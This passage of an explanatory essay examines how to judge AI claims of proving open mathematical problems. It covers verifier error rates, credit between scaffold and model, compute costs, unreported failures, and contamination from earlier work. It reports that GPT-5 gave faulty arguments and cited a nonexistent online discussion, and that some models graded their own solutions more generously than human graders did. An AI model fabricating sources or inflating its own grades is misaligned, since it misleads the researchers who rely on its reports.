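*AutoformBench* measured how much feedback from Lean can matter. With all their tools, a Gemini model and GPT-5.6 Sol solved between 36 and 45 of 72 problems. Removing only the tool for running Lean code interactively, or only a tool for searching Lean's library, made little difference. Without either way to get feedback from Lean, the Gemini model solved 1 problem and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 4. "Verified in Lean" could describe results from either condition, although the systems' abilities were very different.

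However, feedback cannot give a model a mathematical idea it lacks. For its benchmark of theorems from recent research papers, MathArena gave models Lean, library search and a tool that ran the same checks as the grader. The best model in May 2026, GPT-5.5, proved 17 percent of the theorems.

When the verifier is another language model, its error rate determines how much readers can trust the proofs it accepts. Suppose a system writes 1,000 drafts, of which 10 are correct, and its verifier accepts 90 percent of the correct drafts and 10 percent of the wrong ones. It accepts 9 correct proofs and 99 wrong ones, so an accepted proof has about an 8 percent chance of being correct. If the verifier accepted only 0.1 percent of the wrong drafts, about one would get through, and the chance would rise to about 90 percent. Harder problems produce fewer correct drafts, so the verifier must accept a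 smaller share of the wrong ones to be equally reliable.

Repeated checks help if the mistakes are independent. A verifier that misses an error one time in ten would then miss it five times in a row only once in 100,000. But Huang and Yang used the same model to write and check the proofs. If the model gets a theorem wrong, it may get it wrong on every check. They observed that their verifier seldom missed critical errors, but they did not measure how often it did.

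MathArena measured this kind of bias when it graded the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Human graders gave Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's solutions 74 percent, while Gemini gave them 86 percent. Claude Opus 4.6 gave its own solutions 59 percent, while the humans gave them 47 percent. As a grader, GPT-5.4 came within a percentage point of the human score for every model in the comparison. The scaffold also affects verifiers. *Veritas* (2026) had models build verifiers for agent tasks such as coding. With the same model, reliability scores on one benchmark ranged from 0.16 to 0.73 depending on the scaffold. These tasks were not proofs, but the result is a reason to ask for the error rate of the whole verifier, not just the name of its model.

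### One company's scaffold, another company's model

On November 6, 2026, the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed in 2008. The conjecture implies that on random data, which almost never have a hidden pattern to exploit, a quantum computer cannot get by with exponentially fewer reads of its input than an ordinary computer. Root.cz's *Důkaz významné matematické domněnky o kvantových počítačích nalezen s pomocí AI* describes the conjecture mathematically as the claim that if the values of a low-degree polynomial vary enough, at least one of its input variables must have a large influence on them.

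Clark's *Import AI 480* quotes PSI's announcement, which credits the result to a research system developed at PSI "running a non-public Anthropic model". The system had a complete proof on the third day of the run. PSI then ran it on related problems, and it improved the result twice. Infobae's *Una startup dice que una IA inédita de Anthropic resolvió un problema* (2026) adds that several instances of the model ran on PSI's own infrastructure, and that PSI did not identify the model. UA.News' *AI at PSI helped solve an 18-year quantum computing problem*, which retells a TechCrunch report, identifies the model as Fable 5.2 and says PSI had early access to it. PSI held the result back until the model was close to release and used the time to show the proof to specialists.

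The company released much of what a reader needs to check the result. It published the paper and the Lean files, and two independent implementations of Lean confirmed the four final theorems. Infobae reports that the company's documentation acknowledges, besides the usual limits of a Lean check, that one theorem relies on outside work that nobody had formalized. Aaronson wrote that he did not fully understand the proof but believed it to be correct. Four Stanford researchers who had proved a special case in August read the new proof and, according to PSI, called it an enormous result.

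AI models produced the mathematical statements, the first draft of the paper and the Lean formalization. PSI's David Turturean built the system, gave it the problem, reviewed the paper and took responsibility for its correctness. The proof builds on earlier mathematics by Shachar Lovett, Jiapeng Zhang and David Reimer. The main new step in the proof is a combinatorial inequality, which the system proved by using determinants to pair up binary inputs.

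News accounts gave credit differently. Infobae's headline credits an unreleased Anthropic AI. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, credits the startup in his heading, and UA.News writes that Turturean used the model to solve the problem. PSI's own wording is the most accurate because it names both the system and the model, but it does not show how much each contributed.

To find out how much the model and PSI's scaffold each contributed, someone would have to run the same model in an ordinary scaffold and a different model in PSI's. If the Anthropic model found the proof in a plain loop, PSI's software would have contributed little. If several other models succeeded in PSI's system, the choice of model would matter less. Perhaps only the combination works, in which case the credit can't be meaningfully divided. None of these accounts reports such a comparison, and now that the proof is public,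 a rerun on the same conjecture would need a model that hasn't seen it.

The accounts also leave out how many instances ran, what each one did and whether Lean guided the search or only checked its output. PSI's co-founder Matt Pines told Semafor (*Startup launches AI physics lab to maximize data center efficiency*, 2026) that the company's AI physicists have "hard verifiers" to catch confident errors. He also mentioned memory systems and simulation software to TechCrunch, but neither remark establishes what the system used for this proof. The evidence supports the claim that PSI's system, running Fable 5.2 with Turturean in charge, proved the conjecture, but does not yet show that a customer who buys access to the model could do the same, or that PSI could have done it with another company's model.

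### Questions to ask about the system

A lab can answer most of these questions in a few sentences without publishing its code:

1. What are the exact name and version of each model, and what reasoning effort and token limits did the lab set? Can outsiders use the same version?
2. Which tools did the system have, and how many times could it call them?
3. Did it have internet access? MathArena turns off web search for its research questions because the answers are in public papers. Huang and Yang passed over stronger versions of their three models partly because they could not turn search off.
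4. How many agents ran, what roles did they have, and what could they share with one another?
5. Which verifier ran during the search, and which ran only afterwards? How often does each accept a wrong proof, and who measured that?
6. What happened when the lab ran the same model without the scaffold, or another model inside it?

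## Counting the compute and the attempts

A system might prove a conjecture on its first attempt for $50, or on its thousandth for $50,000. To tell these cases apart, a reader needs to know how much the lab spent on the problem it solved. The number of other problems the lab tried is just as important.

### Repeated attempts at one problem

Suppose a system has probability p of proving a certain conjecture in one attempt, so it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, meaning that the outcome of one has no bearing on the others, the probability that k attempts all fail is 1 − p multiplied by itself k times. The probability of at least one success is therefore:

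1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each attempt succeeds with probability p = 2 percent and a lab makes k = 100 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87 percent. A lab that made 100 attempts would therefore usually have a proof to announce, even though somebody who asked the system once would almost certainly get nothing. With 35 attempts, the chance of at least one success is already slightly above 50 percent.

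The expected cost of a success is the cost of one attempt divided by p, the probability that an attempt succeeds. If each attempt costs $50 and the lab needs 50 attempts on average to get a success, it should expect to spend $2,500, although the winning attempt costs only $50.

*Pass@k* is the share of problems that a system solves in at least one of k attempts. Results reported this way look more comparable than they are, because an attempt has no standard size. In *h1*, Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) describe a simple scaffold from Meta that keeps a model working on a Lean proof until a checker accepts it or the money runs out. They point out that one rival system allows up to 16 revisions of its proof plan in a single attempt and another allows 50 rounds of work, yet both results are reported as pass@1. Some of Meta's successful attempts ran for days, the longest for 95 hours.

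A long attempt can be better value than several short ones. On five open Erdős problems, single h1 attempts succeeded 82.5 percent of the time at an average cost of $138, failures included. Reaching at least that rate with three attempts per problem cost $202. The comparison covered only problems that every system in it had solved at least once, so 82.5 percent is not a success rate for open problems in general.

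### Recognizing the right attempt

The 87 percent counts as a capability only if someone can pick out a correct proof. In the example, 100 attempts produce two correct proofs on average. A lab that chose among them at random would have a 2 percent chance of choosing a correct one, the same as with a single attempt. Pass@k doesn't measure the ability to choose, because the grader checks all k answers and gives credit if any of them is right. In best-of-n, the system has to choose which answer to submit, so the score also depends on how well it chooses.

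Choosing among formal proofs costs almost nothing because Lean can check them. Answers to a few other problems are also easy to check, such as those that ask for a graph or a polynomial with some rare property. For a proof in ordinary prose, the lab needs either people or a verifier model, which may make mistakes. If a mathematician takes two hours to referee each draft, 100 attempts require 200 hours. At $100 an hour, the refereeing costs $20,000, four times the $5,000 spent on generating the attempts.

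### When attempts fail together

A system with an average success rate of 2 percent might have a 2 percent chance on every problem in a collection, in which case 100 attempts at each would solve about 87 percent of them. Or it might always solve 2 percent of the problems and never solve the rest, in which case 100 attempts at each would solve no more problems than one attempt.

Real systems fall somewhere in between, and one set of experiments suggests where. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) tested whether AI systems could prove or disprove, in Lean, 68 open conjectures from erdosproblems.com, a catalogue that Bloom maintains. After the main test, they made many further attempts with a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra. Counting every completed attempt, Astra solved one conjecture six times out of six, another four out of four, and three more in some attempts but not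 others. On 56 other conjectures, all 172 attempts failed.

Of these 192 attempts, 14 succeeded, or about 7 percent. If every attempt had an independent 7 percent chance of success, Astra would have solved about 13 of the 61 conjectures, but it solved only 5. The comparison is imperfect because the attempts had different budgets and settings, but the successes are concentrated in far too few conjectures for the formula to fit.

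That is unsurprising, because copies of one model share the same training and often start from the same prompt. If a proof needs an idea that the model never comes up with, every attempt will fail. Moalla and colleagues made 16 attempts at Erdős problem 125, and Lean ran out of time in all of them, although a more elaborate system from Google DeepMind had solved the problem with the same model. Dependence between attempts can also help, because when a scaffold passes lessons from a failed attempt to the next one, the later attempt may have a better chance than the first.

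A lab that quotes a success rate should therefore report it for each problem. An outsider who puts an average rate into the formula will usually overestimate what more attempts would achieve.

### Turning tokens and hours into dollars

Labs report computing in several units, and dollars are the easiest to compare. For tokens, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, use a simple sum:

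cost = (new input × its price) + (cached input × its price) + (output × its price)

Input is text that the model reads. Cached input is text it has already read in the same session, which the provider can process again with little compute. Output includes the chain of thought as well as the answer.

The mix of token types matters a lot because output can cost 100 times as much as cached input, as Moalla and colleagues note. At made-up prices of $0.10 per million tokens for cached input and $10 for output, a billion tokens would cost $100 if they were all cached input and $10,000 if they were all output. Agents that work for hours constantly reread their own files, so a huge token total may be mostly cheap cached input.

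| Unit | How to convert it | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | Multiply each kind by its price, then add | The mix of input, cached input and output |
| Agent-hours | Multiply by average spending per agent-hour | Idle time, and how much each agent writes |
| Processor-hours | Multiply by the rental price of the chip | The type of chip and how busy it was |
| Subscription hours | Price the same tokens on a pay-per-token service | Token use, usage limits and any subsidy |
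| Dollars | No conversion | Whose prices apply, and which runs the total covers |

There is no general rate for converting agent-hours into dollars. In Adamczewski and Bloom's 14 successful attempts, Astra cost between about $9 and $22 per hour of working time. At those rates, 1,000 agent-hours would cost about $9,000 to $22,000. An agent that spends most of its time waiting for Lean would cost less per hour, and one that starts several helpers would cost more.

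Processor-hours are easier to convert to dollars if the lab names the chip. Tsoukalas and colleagues' system could call AlphaProof, a specialized Lean prover, which used about 27.5 hours on Google's own chips per problem, priced at $60. They leave this cost out of their charts but report that including it would not change how the versions of their system compare.

Subscription hours are the least informative unit. Suppose a user on a $200-a-month plan gets a proof after ten hours. Prorated over the month, those hours cost $2.74. If the user subscribed just for this problem, the proof cost $200. At $15 an hour, a typical rate in Adamczewski and Bloom's attempts, it would cost $150. All of these figures are defensible, so the user should name the plan and, if possible, report how many tokens the model used.

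A lab that reports a cost in dollars should also explain which price it used and how it counted failed attempts. A lab running its own model doesn't pay the list price, but an outsider repeating the work would, so the list price is usually more useful. The treatment of failures can matter more than the choice of price. Moalla and colleagues give two costs for solving all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam competition with the model Claude Opus 4.7. Four attempts at every problem cost $105.82 per problem, while the best of up to six attempts, with the failures left out, cost $29.01.

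### The ten Astra proofs

On August 1, 2026, OpenAI announced what it called "a selection of ten results" on long-standing open problems, in areas from sphere packing to group theory and quantum complexity. Its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* credits the mathematical arguments to an internal version of Astra. It estimates that the tokens "needed to find solutions to these problems" would cost roughly $2,000 at the prices of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model already on sale.

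Readers disagreed about what the $2,000 paid for. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* gives it as the total for all ten results. Willison (2026) read it as less than $2,000 per result. OpenAI's wording, "the total number of tokens", favors the first reading, which makes the average about $200 per problem.

The $2,000 figure is too low for anyone using Astra. Adamczewski and Bloom also used Sol's prices at first, because OpenAI had not yet published Astra's. When they recalculated with Astra's prices, their costs were 1.8 to 2.0 times as high. If OpenAI's runs had a similar mix of tokens, the cost would be nearly $4,000, which is still low for ten results of this kind.

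The figure almost certainly leaves out formalization. According to OpenAI, after the model found the arguments, people used it to turn them into manuscripts, and it then wrote the Lean versions. Neither step is part of finding a solution. The figure also excludes the staff time needed to choose the problems, set up the runs and prepare a paper of nearly 250 pages, because it is a price for tokens.

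It is less clear whether the figure includes failed runs. "Needed to find solutions" could cover every run on the ten problems or only the runs that worked. On either reading, the figure excludes the problems that Astra failed to solve. Willison noted on the day of the announcement that there was no news on how many problems OpenAI had spent money on without solving them.

Adamczewski and Bloom's records show how large this omission can be. They spent over $220,000 on all their attempts, or over $44,000 for each of the five conjectures that Astra solved. The cheapest successful attempts on those five cost $47, $154, $363, $405 and $617, a total of $1,586. They could therefore have truthfully announced that Astra had solved five open Erdős problems with less than $1,600 worth of tokens.

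OpenAI's own ratio may have been much better. Its ten problems may have suited Astra, and OpenAI may have tried few others. The $2,000 is good evidence that a successful search can be cheap, but a mathematician can't use it to work out how much to budget for solving an open problem with Astra.

### Reporting only the successes

Imagine three labs that each spend $300 on every problem they try.

| | Problems tried | Success rate | Proofs announced | Total spending per proof |
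|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab A | 10 | 50% | 5 | $600 |
| Lab B | 100 | 5% | 5 | $6,000 |
| Lab C | 1,000 | 0.5% | 5 | $60,000 |

A mathematician who brings one problem of similar difficulty has an even chance of getting a proof from Lab A's system and a 1 in 200 chance with Lab C's. Yet the labs' announcements look equally impressive if they publish only their proofs and the cost of the winning runs. Announcing more proofs doesn't by itself reveal the difference. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) recounts that OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems on October 6, 2026. To judge that total, readers also need to know how many problems OpenAI tried.

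Lab C's system could still be useful. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), Tao called current models very good at searching big lists of problems for low-hanging fruit, which he described as tedious work that people don't want to do. Finding the five easiest problems among 1,000 is a different skill from solving a problem that somebody else has chosen, and readers can't tell from an announcement of five proofs which skill the system used.

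Leaving out the failures also makes the average run look cheaper than it was, because a run stops when it finds a proof and otherwise continues until it reaches its limit. In Adamczewski and Bloom's main test, the two successes cost $218 and $247, and the failures all used their full budgets.

### AlphaProof Nexus: 9 of 353

Google DeepMind has published two of the most informative *attempt records*, lists of the problems a lab tried and how each attempt ended. The first is Tsoukalas and colleagues' paper on AlphaProof Nexus, a system in which several agents write Lean proofs, rank one another's drafts and call AlphaProof for smaller steps. The team ran it on all 353 Erdős statements that were in Formal Conjectures, a public library of open problems written in Lean, as of early February 2026. The system stopped work on a statement after 3,000 working sessions without a proof. It solved 9,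 or 2.5 percent.

The paper's abstract gives the cost as "a few hundred dollars" per problem, but the detailed cost comparison covers only the nine successes. Tsoukalas and colleagues acknowledge that these figures exclude part of the cost of discovery, because they had to search all 353 statements to find the ones within reach. They don't give a total, but at $300 per statement it would be about $106,000, or nearly $11,800 per success. The real figure was probably higher, because the failed searches ran until they reached the limit.

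Even if all the Lean proofs are correct, "solved nine Erdős problems" would be an overstatement. Adamczewski and Bloom found that the nine statements belong to seven problems in Bloom's catalogue, and that the system had unambiguously resolved only four of those problems. Of the other three, it settled two of the three parts of one and proved a variant of the main question in another. Whether it resolved the third depends on which of several meanings of "density" Erdős intended.

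The team did not choose the problems. Volunteers had already decided which ones to formalize, which left unusually little room for cherry-picking. Tsoukalas and colleagues note that this favors problems that are easy to state in Lean, so the 2.5 percent figure may not carry over to other kinds of mathematics.

For their second experiment, they had a Gemini model select 500 of 2,649 open conjectures in an online encyclopedia of integer sequences, choosing ones that were interesting, not famous and good candidates for automated proof. The system proved 44 of the 492 that remained after a software upgrade, or 8.9 percent, more than three times its rate on the Erdős statements. The filtering and the subject may each explain some of the difference, but the two percentages alone cannot separate their effects.

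The same paper later reports that a much simpler agent, which just alternated between writing Lean and reading the errors, also solved all nine statements, given 100 attempts at each. But the team tested it only on statements that the full system had already solved, so its success rate on the whole list could be higher or lower than 2.5 percent.

### Aletheia: 700 problems and five new solutions

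DeepMind's other record concerns Aletheia, an agent that writes, checks and revises proofs in ordinary mathematical language, so Lean did not filter its answers and people had to judge them. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) ran Aletheia on 700 conjectures that Bloom's catalogue listed as open.

| Stage | Number | Share of the 700 |
|---|---|---|
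| Conjectures tried | 700 | 100% |
| Candidate solutions after the AI's own checking | 212 | 30% |
| Candidates that experts could grade | 200 | 29% |
| Technically correct | 63 | 9% |
| Correct answers to the intended question | 13 | 1.9% |
| Apparently new solutions by the system | 5 | 0.7% |

A lab could base an announcement on almost any row of this table. Experts graded 200 candidates and found that 137 were wrong, even though the system's own verifier had accepted them. Another 50 were valid proofs but didn't address the intended question, often because loose wording in the original allowed a trivial reading. The experts found solutions to 8 of the remaining 13 in earlier publications.

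Even the last number has changed. Feng and colleagues reclassify one solution in their revised version as an independent rediscovery of earlier work, reducing the count to five. Liu credits Aletheia with four.

*From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, explains why 13 out of 700 should not be called a success rate. The 13 include old solutions that the team found in the literature as well as new proofs. The 700 are entries labelled "open", but nobody had confirmed that each one was still unsolved. The figure for new proofs is 5 in 700, or 1 in 140, although some of the 700 had already been solved.

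Feng and colleagues concluded that the solved problems had probably stayed open because they were obscure rather than difficult. This weakens the result, but readers know it only because the team published the whole record. If DeepMind had announced only the five solutions to open Erdős problems, the claim would have been accurate, but most people would have thought the system much stronger than it was.

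To find five new proofs, experts had to assess 212 candidates and then check the surviving ones against the literature. A lab that reported only the cost of running the model would leave out much of this work.

### What a list fixed in advance adds

A record of attempts published after the runs depends on the lab's honesty and bookkeeping. Someone has to decide whether an early trial counted, or whether to include a problem that turned out to be badly stated. If the tester publishes a list of problems and a budget before the runs begin, those decisions come before anyone knows which choices would make the system look better.

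Adamczewski and Bloom designed their benchmark around this idea. Bloom picked its 68 conjectures from 652 open ones, looking for problems whose solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. Each of five models got one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours and no human help. GPT-6 Astra solved two, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. The zeros are informative too, because every model had the same conjectures and limits.

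The rules also excluded a result that a lab would have had good reason to lead with in a press release. During the main test, Astra disproved the first problem in Bloom's catalogue, which Erdős posed in 1931 at the age of 18. The attempt cost $405 after the price correction, so Adamczewski and Bloom left it out of the score and reported it separately.

At $300 per attempt, with two successes in 68, the expected cost per solution is about $10,000. But with so few successes, a true success rate between about 1 and 10 percent would fit the data reasonably well, so the cost could plausibly be anywhere from $3,000 to $30,000. The problems are also not fully independent. Seven of them concern Sidon sets, which are sets of whole numbers whose pairwise sums are all different, and Adamczewski and Bloom accept that a single insight might settle all seven.

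This $10,000 and OpenAI's $200 per problem cover different problems and different work, so the gap between them doesn't show that OpenAI hid 49 failures for every success. Bloom chose from the problems that remained open in August 2026, after AI systems had solved some of the easier ones. OpenAI's ten results alone had settled three of the catalogue's problems. His benchmark also requires a Lean proof within the budget, while OpenAI's figure covers only the search for an argument.

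A fixed list of problems controls only the tester's own runs. Epoch AI maintains another public list, FrontierMath: Open Problems, whose solutions a computer program can check. According to *About FrontierMath*, Epoch's staff run each model four times on each problem, with up to a million output tokens per run. Epoch also sells access to the checking programs, and OpenAI was the only buyer when the list launched in July 2026. A lab with access could try the whole list privately as often as it liked and announce only its successes. The lab would have to report its private runs too before those successes could count as a rate.

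Epoch's staff estimate, very roughly, that between 10 and 40 percent of the problems on its list have no solution of the kind the programs can check. A perfect system would therefore score below 100 percent by an unknown margin.

### The minimum to ask for

AGMAI, the advisory group that also asks labs for challenge files, wants labs to publish the time and estimated computing cost of each result. When a lab releases many results at once, the group wants it to explain how many comparable problems its models failed to solve and how it chose them. The costs of the released results don't cover the computing spent on those failures, so a reader should also ask for the total. The table compares three of the cases above against these standards.

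| What to ask for | Astra's ten proofs | AlphaProof Nexus on Erdős problems | Astra on FrontierMath Erdős |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per solved problem | About $200 in tokens, at Sol's prices | A few hundred dollars, for successes only | About $10,000, including failures |
| Total cost, including failures | Not in the announcement | Not in the paper | About $20,000 |
| Problems tried | Not in the announcement | 353 statements | 68 conjectures |
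| How the problems were chosen | "A selection"; no method given | Every Erdős statement in a public library | By an expert, before the test |

If a lab will add only one figure to its announcement, the most useful is usually the number of problems it tried. Outsiders can roughly estimate the cost of a failed run from public prices and the cost of the successful runs, but they have no comparable way to estimate how many failures there were.

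## Tracing training data and earlier work

A system that proves a conjecture on its first attempt, with little computation, may be very good at that kind of problem, or it may have had access to the answer. *Contamination* means that a problem's solution, or something close to it, was in the model's training data or in anything the model could look up. Lean can't detect contamination, because a correct proof compiles whether it is copied or original.

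A system may not deserve credit for an argument that mathematicians already knew, but producing it can still show capability if the argument was new to the system. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman, 2026) lists criteria for a system that discovers mathematics on its own. Under these criteria, a discovery must go beyond the system's starting knowledge, but people may already know it. By that standard, rediscovering a forgotten theorem from 1961 is impressive if the theorem was missing from the model's training data, but outsiders rarely know whether it was.

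### How a solution can depend on earlier work

Sometimes a published paper already contains the whole answer. Google DeepMind's agent Aletheia found a correct solution to Erdős problem 1089 during its run on 700 conjectures, but an offhand remark in a 1981 paper had already resolved it. According to Feng and colleagues, the paper's writers seem not to have noticed that they had solved an Erdős problem. Aletheia also found a simple counterexample for problem 397, and GPT-5.2 Pro and a Lean system called Aristotle later found the same one. The problem then turned out to be a variant of a question from a 2012 Chinese selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. The systems may have found the same counterexample because they had trained on a solution to the test question, or because the problem has one natural answer.

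In other cases the theorem is new but a main idea is not. When OpenAI announced its ten Astra results in August 2026, it wrote that the problems had "seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade". Scientific American reported that experts soon found recent work behind two of the results. Astra's new bound on how densely balls can fill high-dimensional space relies on an argument that Stephen Miller and a collaborator published in 2016. Its proof that some groups are not *sofic*, meaning that simpler groups cannot approximate them in a certain way, combines ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. OpenAI changed the wording of its announcement and promised small updates to the paper. Miller accused the company of deliberately disregarding earlier work. The overlap supports his complaint about citation, but it can't by itself show that anyone left out his paper on purpose.

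A system with web access can also look things up while it works. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (Chen and Jiang, 2026) explains that Aletheia could use Google Search. A lab that keeps logs can trace this kind of dependence fairly easily, because the logs record which pages the system opened.

Training data may contain machine-made problems that resemble the target. *Data augmentation* adds generated material, such as variants of problems and machine-written proofs, to training data. A model that has practiced on hundreds of similar problems has had a lot of preparation, even if none of this material includes a solution to the target.

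Unpublished work is the hardest source to trace. A mathematician might paste a draft into a chatbot, and if the company trains on such conversations, a later model could learn the draft's ideas. Liu records that researchers said key ideas in the Astra results might have come from their unpublished work, and a dispute over unpublished work by Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge followed OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof.

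### The ten Erdős problems of October 2025

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, posted that GPT-5 had "found solutions" to ten Erdős problems that he called "previously unsolved", and that it had partial results on 11 more. Bloom, whose website catalogues the problems, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had found papers that already contained the solutions. Bloom explained that "open" on his site means only that he doesn't know of a paper that solves the problem. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the episode embarrassing, and Weil deleted the post (Nusca, 2025, *Did OpenAI’s latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?*).

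The mistake came from a small change in wording. The mathematician Mark Sellke had posted earlier that GPT-5 had identified ten problems "listed as open", according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. Weil called them "previously unsolved". The phrase "found solutions" added to the confusion because it can mean either locating a proof or inventing one. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* criticizes the OpenAI researcher Sébastien Bubeck for using that phrase even though he knew what GPT-5 had done.

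Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney described the work in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025). For each problem that Bloom's site listed as open, they gave GPT-5 a link or a screenshot and told it to search the internet for a solution anyway. It found published solutions to ten problems and noteworthy partial results on ten others. Sellke and Sawhney saw no case in which it falsely claimed to have found a correct reference.

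Some of these finds took more than matching keywords. The solution to problem 515 follows from a more general theorem in a 1984 paper that uses different vocabulary and mentions neither Erdős nor his problem. The answer to problem 1043 was a side comment between two theorems in a 1961 paper. Most of the work behind it was in an earlier paper in German, which GPT-5 translated and explained. For problem 750, GPT-5 found a result about a slightly different question and supplied the easy step that turned it into partial progress on Erdős's question.

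The episode showed that GPT-5 could search the mathematical literature by meaning, across vocabularies and languages. It did not show whether GPT-5 could prove any of the ten results, because it was instructed to search. Testing that would have required turning off web access and using a model that had not trained on the papers. The episode also did not show what later models could do. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Bloom himself called the Astra results "big news" in August 2026.

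Overlooked literature remained a common problem. *From Solvers to Research* counts the entries in a community wiki of AI work on Erdős problems, using data up to the end of June 2026. Some entries describe results that AI systems produced with little human involvement and that had no known comparable literature at first. People later found comparable literature for about three in ten of these results, and further searching could raise that share.

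### Proofs without a source

In the October episode, GPT-5 supplied the references itself. Dependence on earlier work is harder to spot when a model gives a proof without naming its source, as happened to the computer scientists Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan. Their case also appears in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*. They were studying codes whose members are graphs on n vertices, and they wanted a code that contains no *cliques* (sets of vertices that are all joined to one another). They asked GPT-5 for the smallest number of constraints on the code, called *parity checks*, that would exclude every clique.

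A simple argument shows that about n checks are enough. GPT-5 first gave several faulty arguments that this was also the minimum, and cited an online discussion that didn't exist. When challenged, it produced an elegant and correct proof that at least n/2 checks, rounded down, are necessary. Guruswami and Gopalan then found a construction showing that this many are enough, which gave them an exact answer to a question they had wondered about for years. Soon afterwards they learned that Noga Alon had published the same answer nearly three years earlier, and that GPT-5's proof was identical to his. When they asked GPT-5 Pro in a fresh session, it named Alon's paper.

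The match with Alon's proof makes copying likely but doesn't prove it, because the argument uses a classical theorem that could have led GPT-5 to the same proof independently. The conversation still looked like a discovery, with false starts, a challenge and then a breakthrough, so false starts in a chain of thought are weak evidence that an idea is original.

Feng and colleagues call this risk "subconscious plagiarism". When they found earlier solutions to four problems that Aletheia had solved, they scanned its reasoning logs and concluded that it had not taken its answers directly from those solutions. They accept that Aletheia might still have absorbed the solutions during training or through intermediate sources.

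The researchers spent longer searching for earlier work than checking whether the proofs were correct. Their count of new solutions, once as high as nine, was five in one version of their paper and four in the revision of February 5, 2026. Every reduction came from reviewing the literature, not from finding mathematical errors. They regard even the final classification as an upper limit on novelty.

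### AlphaProof and machine-made practice problems

AlphaProof, the Lean prover that AlphaProof Nexus uses, shows how far data augmentation can go. Google DeepMind announced in July 2024 that AlphaProof had solved three problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, including one that only five contestants solved. Google DeepMind published the method in *Nature* in November 2025.

People have written relatively few proofs in Lean, so AlphaProof needed another source of training data. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes using a version of the company's Gemini model to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into formal statements. The model produced several versions of each problem, according to the survey *AI for Mathematics* (2026). Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence*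 (2025), a press release about the *Nature* paper, puts the total at 80 million formal statements, or about 80 for each original problem. Some translations were wrong, but Chen and Jiang point out that a mistranslated problem is still a precise statement that the system can try to prove or disprove.

AlphaProof's neural network has about 3 billion adjustable numbers. Given an unfinished Lean proof, it suggests tactics and estimates how promising the current position is. DeepMind trained it by *reinforcement learning*, in which successful attempts change the model so that similar successes become more likely:

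1. The system picks a statement, favoring those it has never solved or solves only sometimes.
2. It searches for a proof or a disproof by trying different tactics.
3. Lean checks the result.
4. The system updates the network with what worked, then moves on to other statements. Statements that keep defeating it get a longer search.

DeepMind ran this loop for weeks before the Olympiad, then again during the contest on variants of the contest problems, a technique called *test-time training*. A language model generates many variants of the target problem, such as simpler cases, generalizations and analogies. In a Lean community (2024) discussion, Jason Rute relayed examples from an interview with DeepMind's Pushmeet Kohli, such as proving a statement only for even numbers or only for numbers below some limit. The network trains on the variants and the target together until it can prove the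 target. DeepMind's system solved one Olympiad problem within minutes but took up to three days on the others it solved.

Chen and Jiang compare test-time training to a mathematician trying special cases before the general problem. The comparison is fair, and the variants AlphaProof generated did not give it anyone's solution. But test-time training changes what "solved the problem" means, because the network that proved a hard Olympiad problem was no longer the one DeepMind had at the start of the contest. Days of practice on the problem's variants had altered it. Chen and Jiang write that such practice often uncovers strategies the original network could not find even after days of searching. Someone with only the original network might therefore be unable to repeat the result.

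A result obtained with test-time training should be credited to the whole procedure, including the generator of problem variants and the extra training. A lab that uses this method should disclose it and count the training as inference compute, since it served to answer one problem. The lab should also report who wrote the variants, because an expert who picks the special case that reveals the main idea has given the system a hint. Success after such training is weak evidence about how the original network would do on unrelated problems.

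Training and testing can also overlap by accident. In the same Lean community discussion, a participant suspected that the published results for DeepSeek-Prover, another Lean system, measured its performance during training, because it had tried each test problem repeatedly during reinforcement learning. The participant conceded that this might be too cynical. Readers can't check this unless the developer reports which problems it used in training.

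### What an outsider can check

A good first step is to divide the proof into its main ideas and search for each one separately. Someone who searched only for a proof that non-sofic groups exist could easily have missed the papers of 2016 and 2019. AI models are useful for these searches, preferably in a fresh session given only the statement of the idea, since that is how GPT-5 Pro found Alon's paper. Bloom, Tao and others have posted failed AI searches on Bloom's site. Sawhney and Sellke call such a failure a "soft certificate" that the solution is unlikely to be in the published literature.

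Finding the same argument in an earlier paper shows who published it first, but not whether the model learned it there. A failed search can't rule out an earlier source, especially an offhand remark like the one that answered problem 1089.

If a paper appeared after the model's training data ended and the system had no web access, the model can't have used it. To establish this, the lab has to give a cut-off date that covers every stage of training, including any late reinforcement learning. Even then, the paper's ideas might have circulated earlier in talks or lecture notes. Dates rule out very little for most old conjectures, because much of the relevant mathematics is older than any modern model.

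Unpublished problems provide a stronger test. First Proof, for example, encrypted its answers. Antena 3's *Un chatbot AI a depășit 30 dintre cei mai buni matematicieni* reports that contributors to Epoch AI's benchmark FrontierMath had to agree to communicate only through the messaging app Signal, because a language model might scan ordinary email and train on it. Eric Wieser explained in a Lean community (2025) discussion that AlphaProof's developers released their proofs of Putnam competition problems as PDFs and deliberately withheld the plain text, because a colleague worried about leakage.

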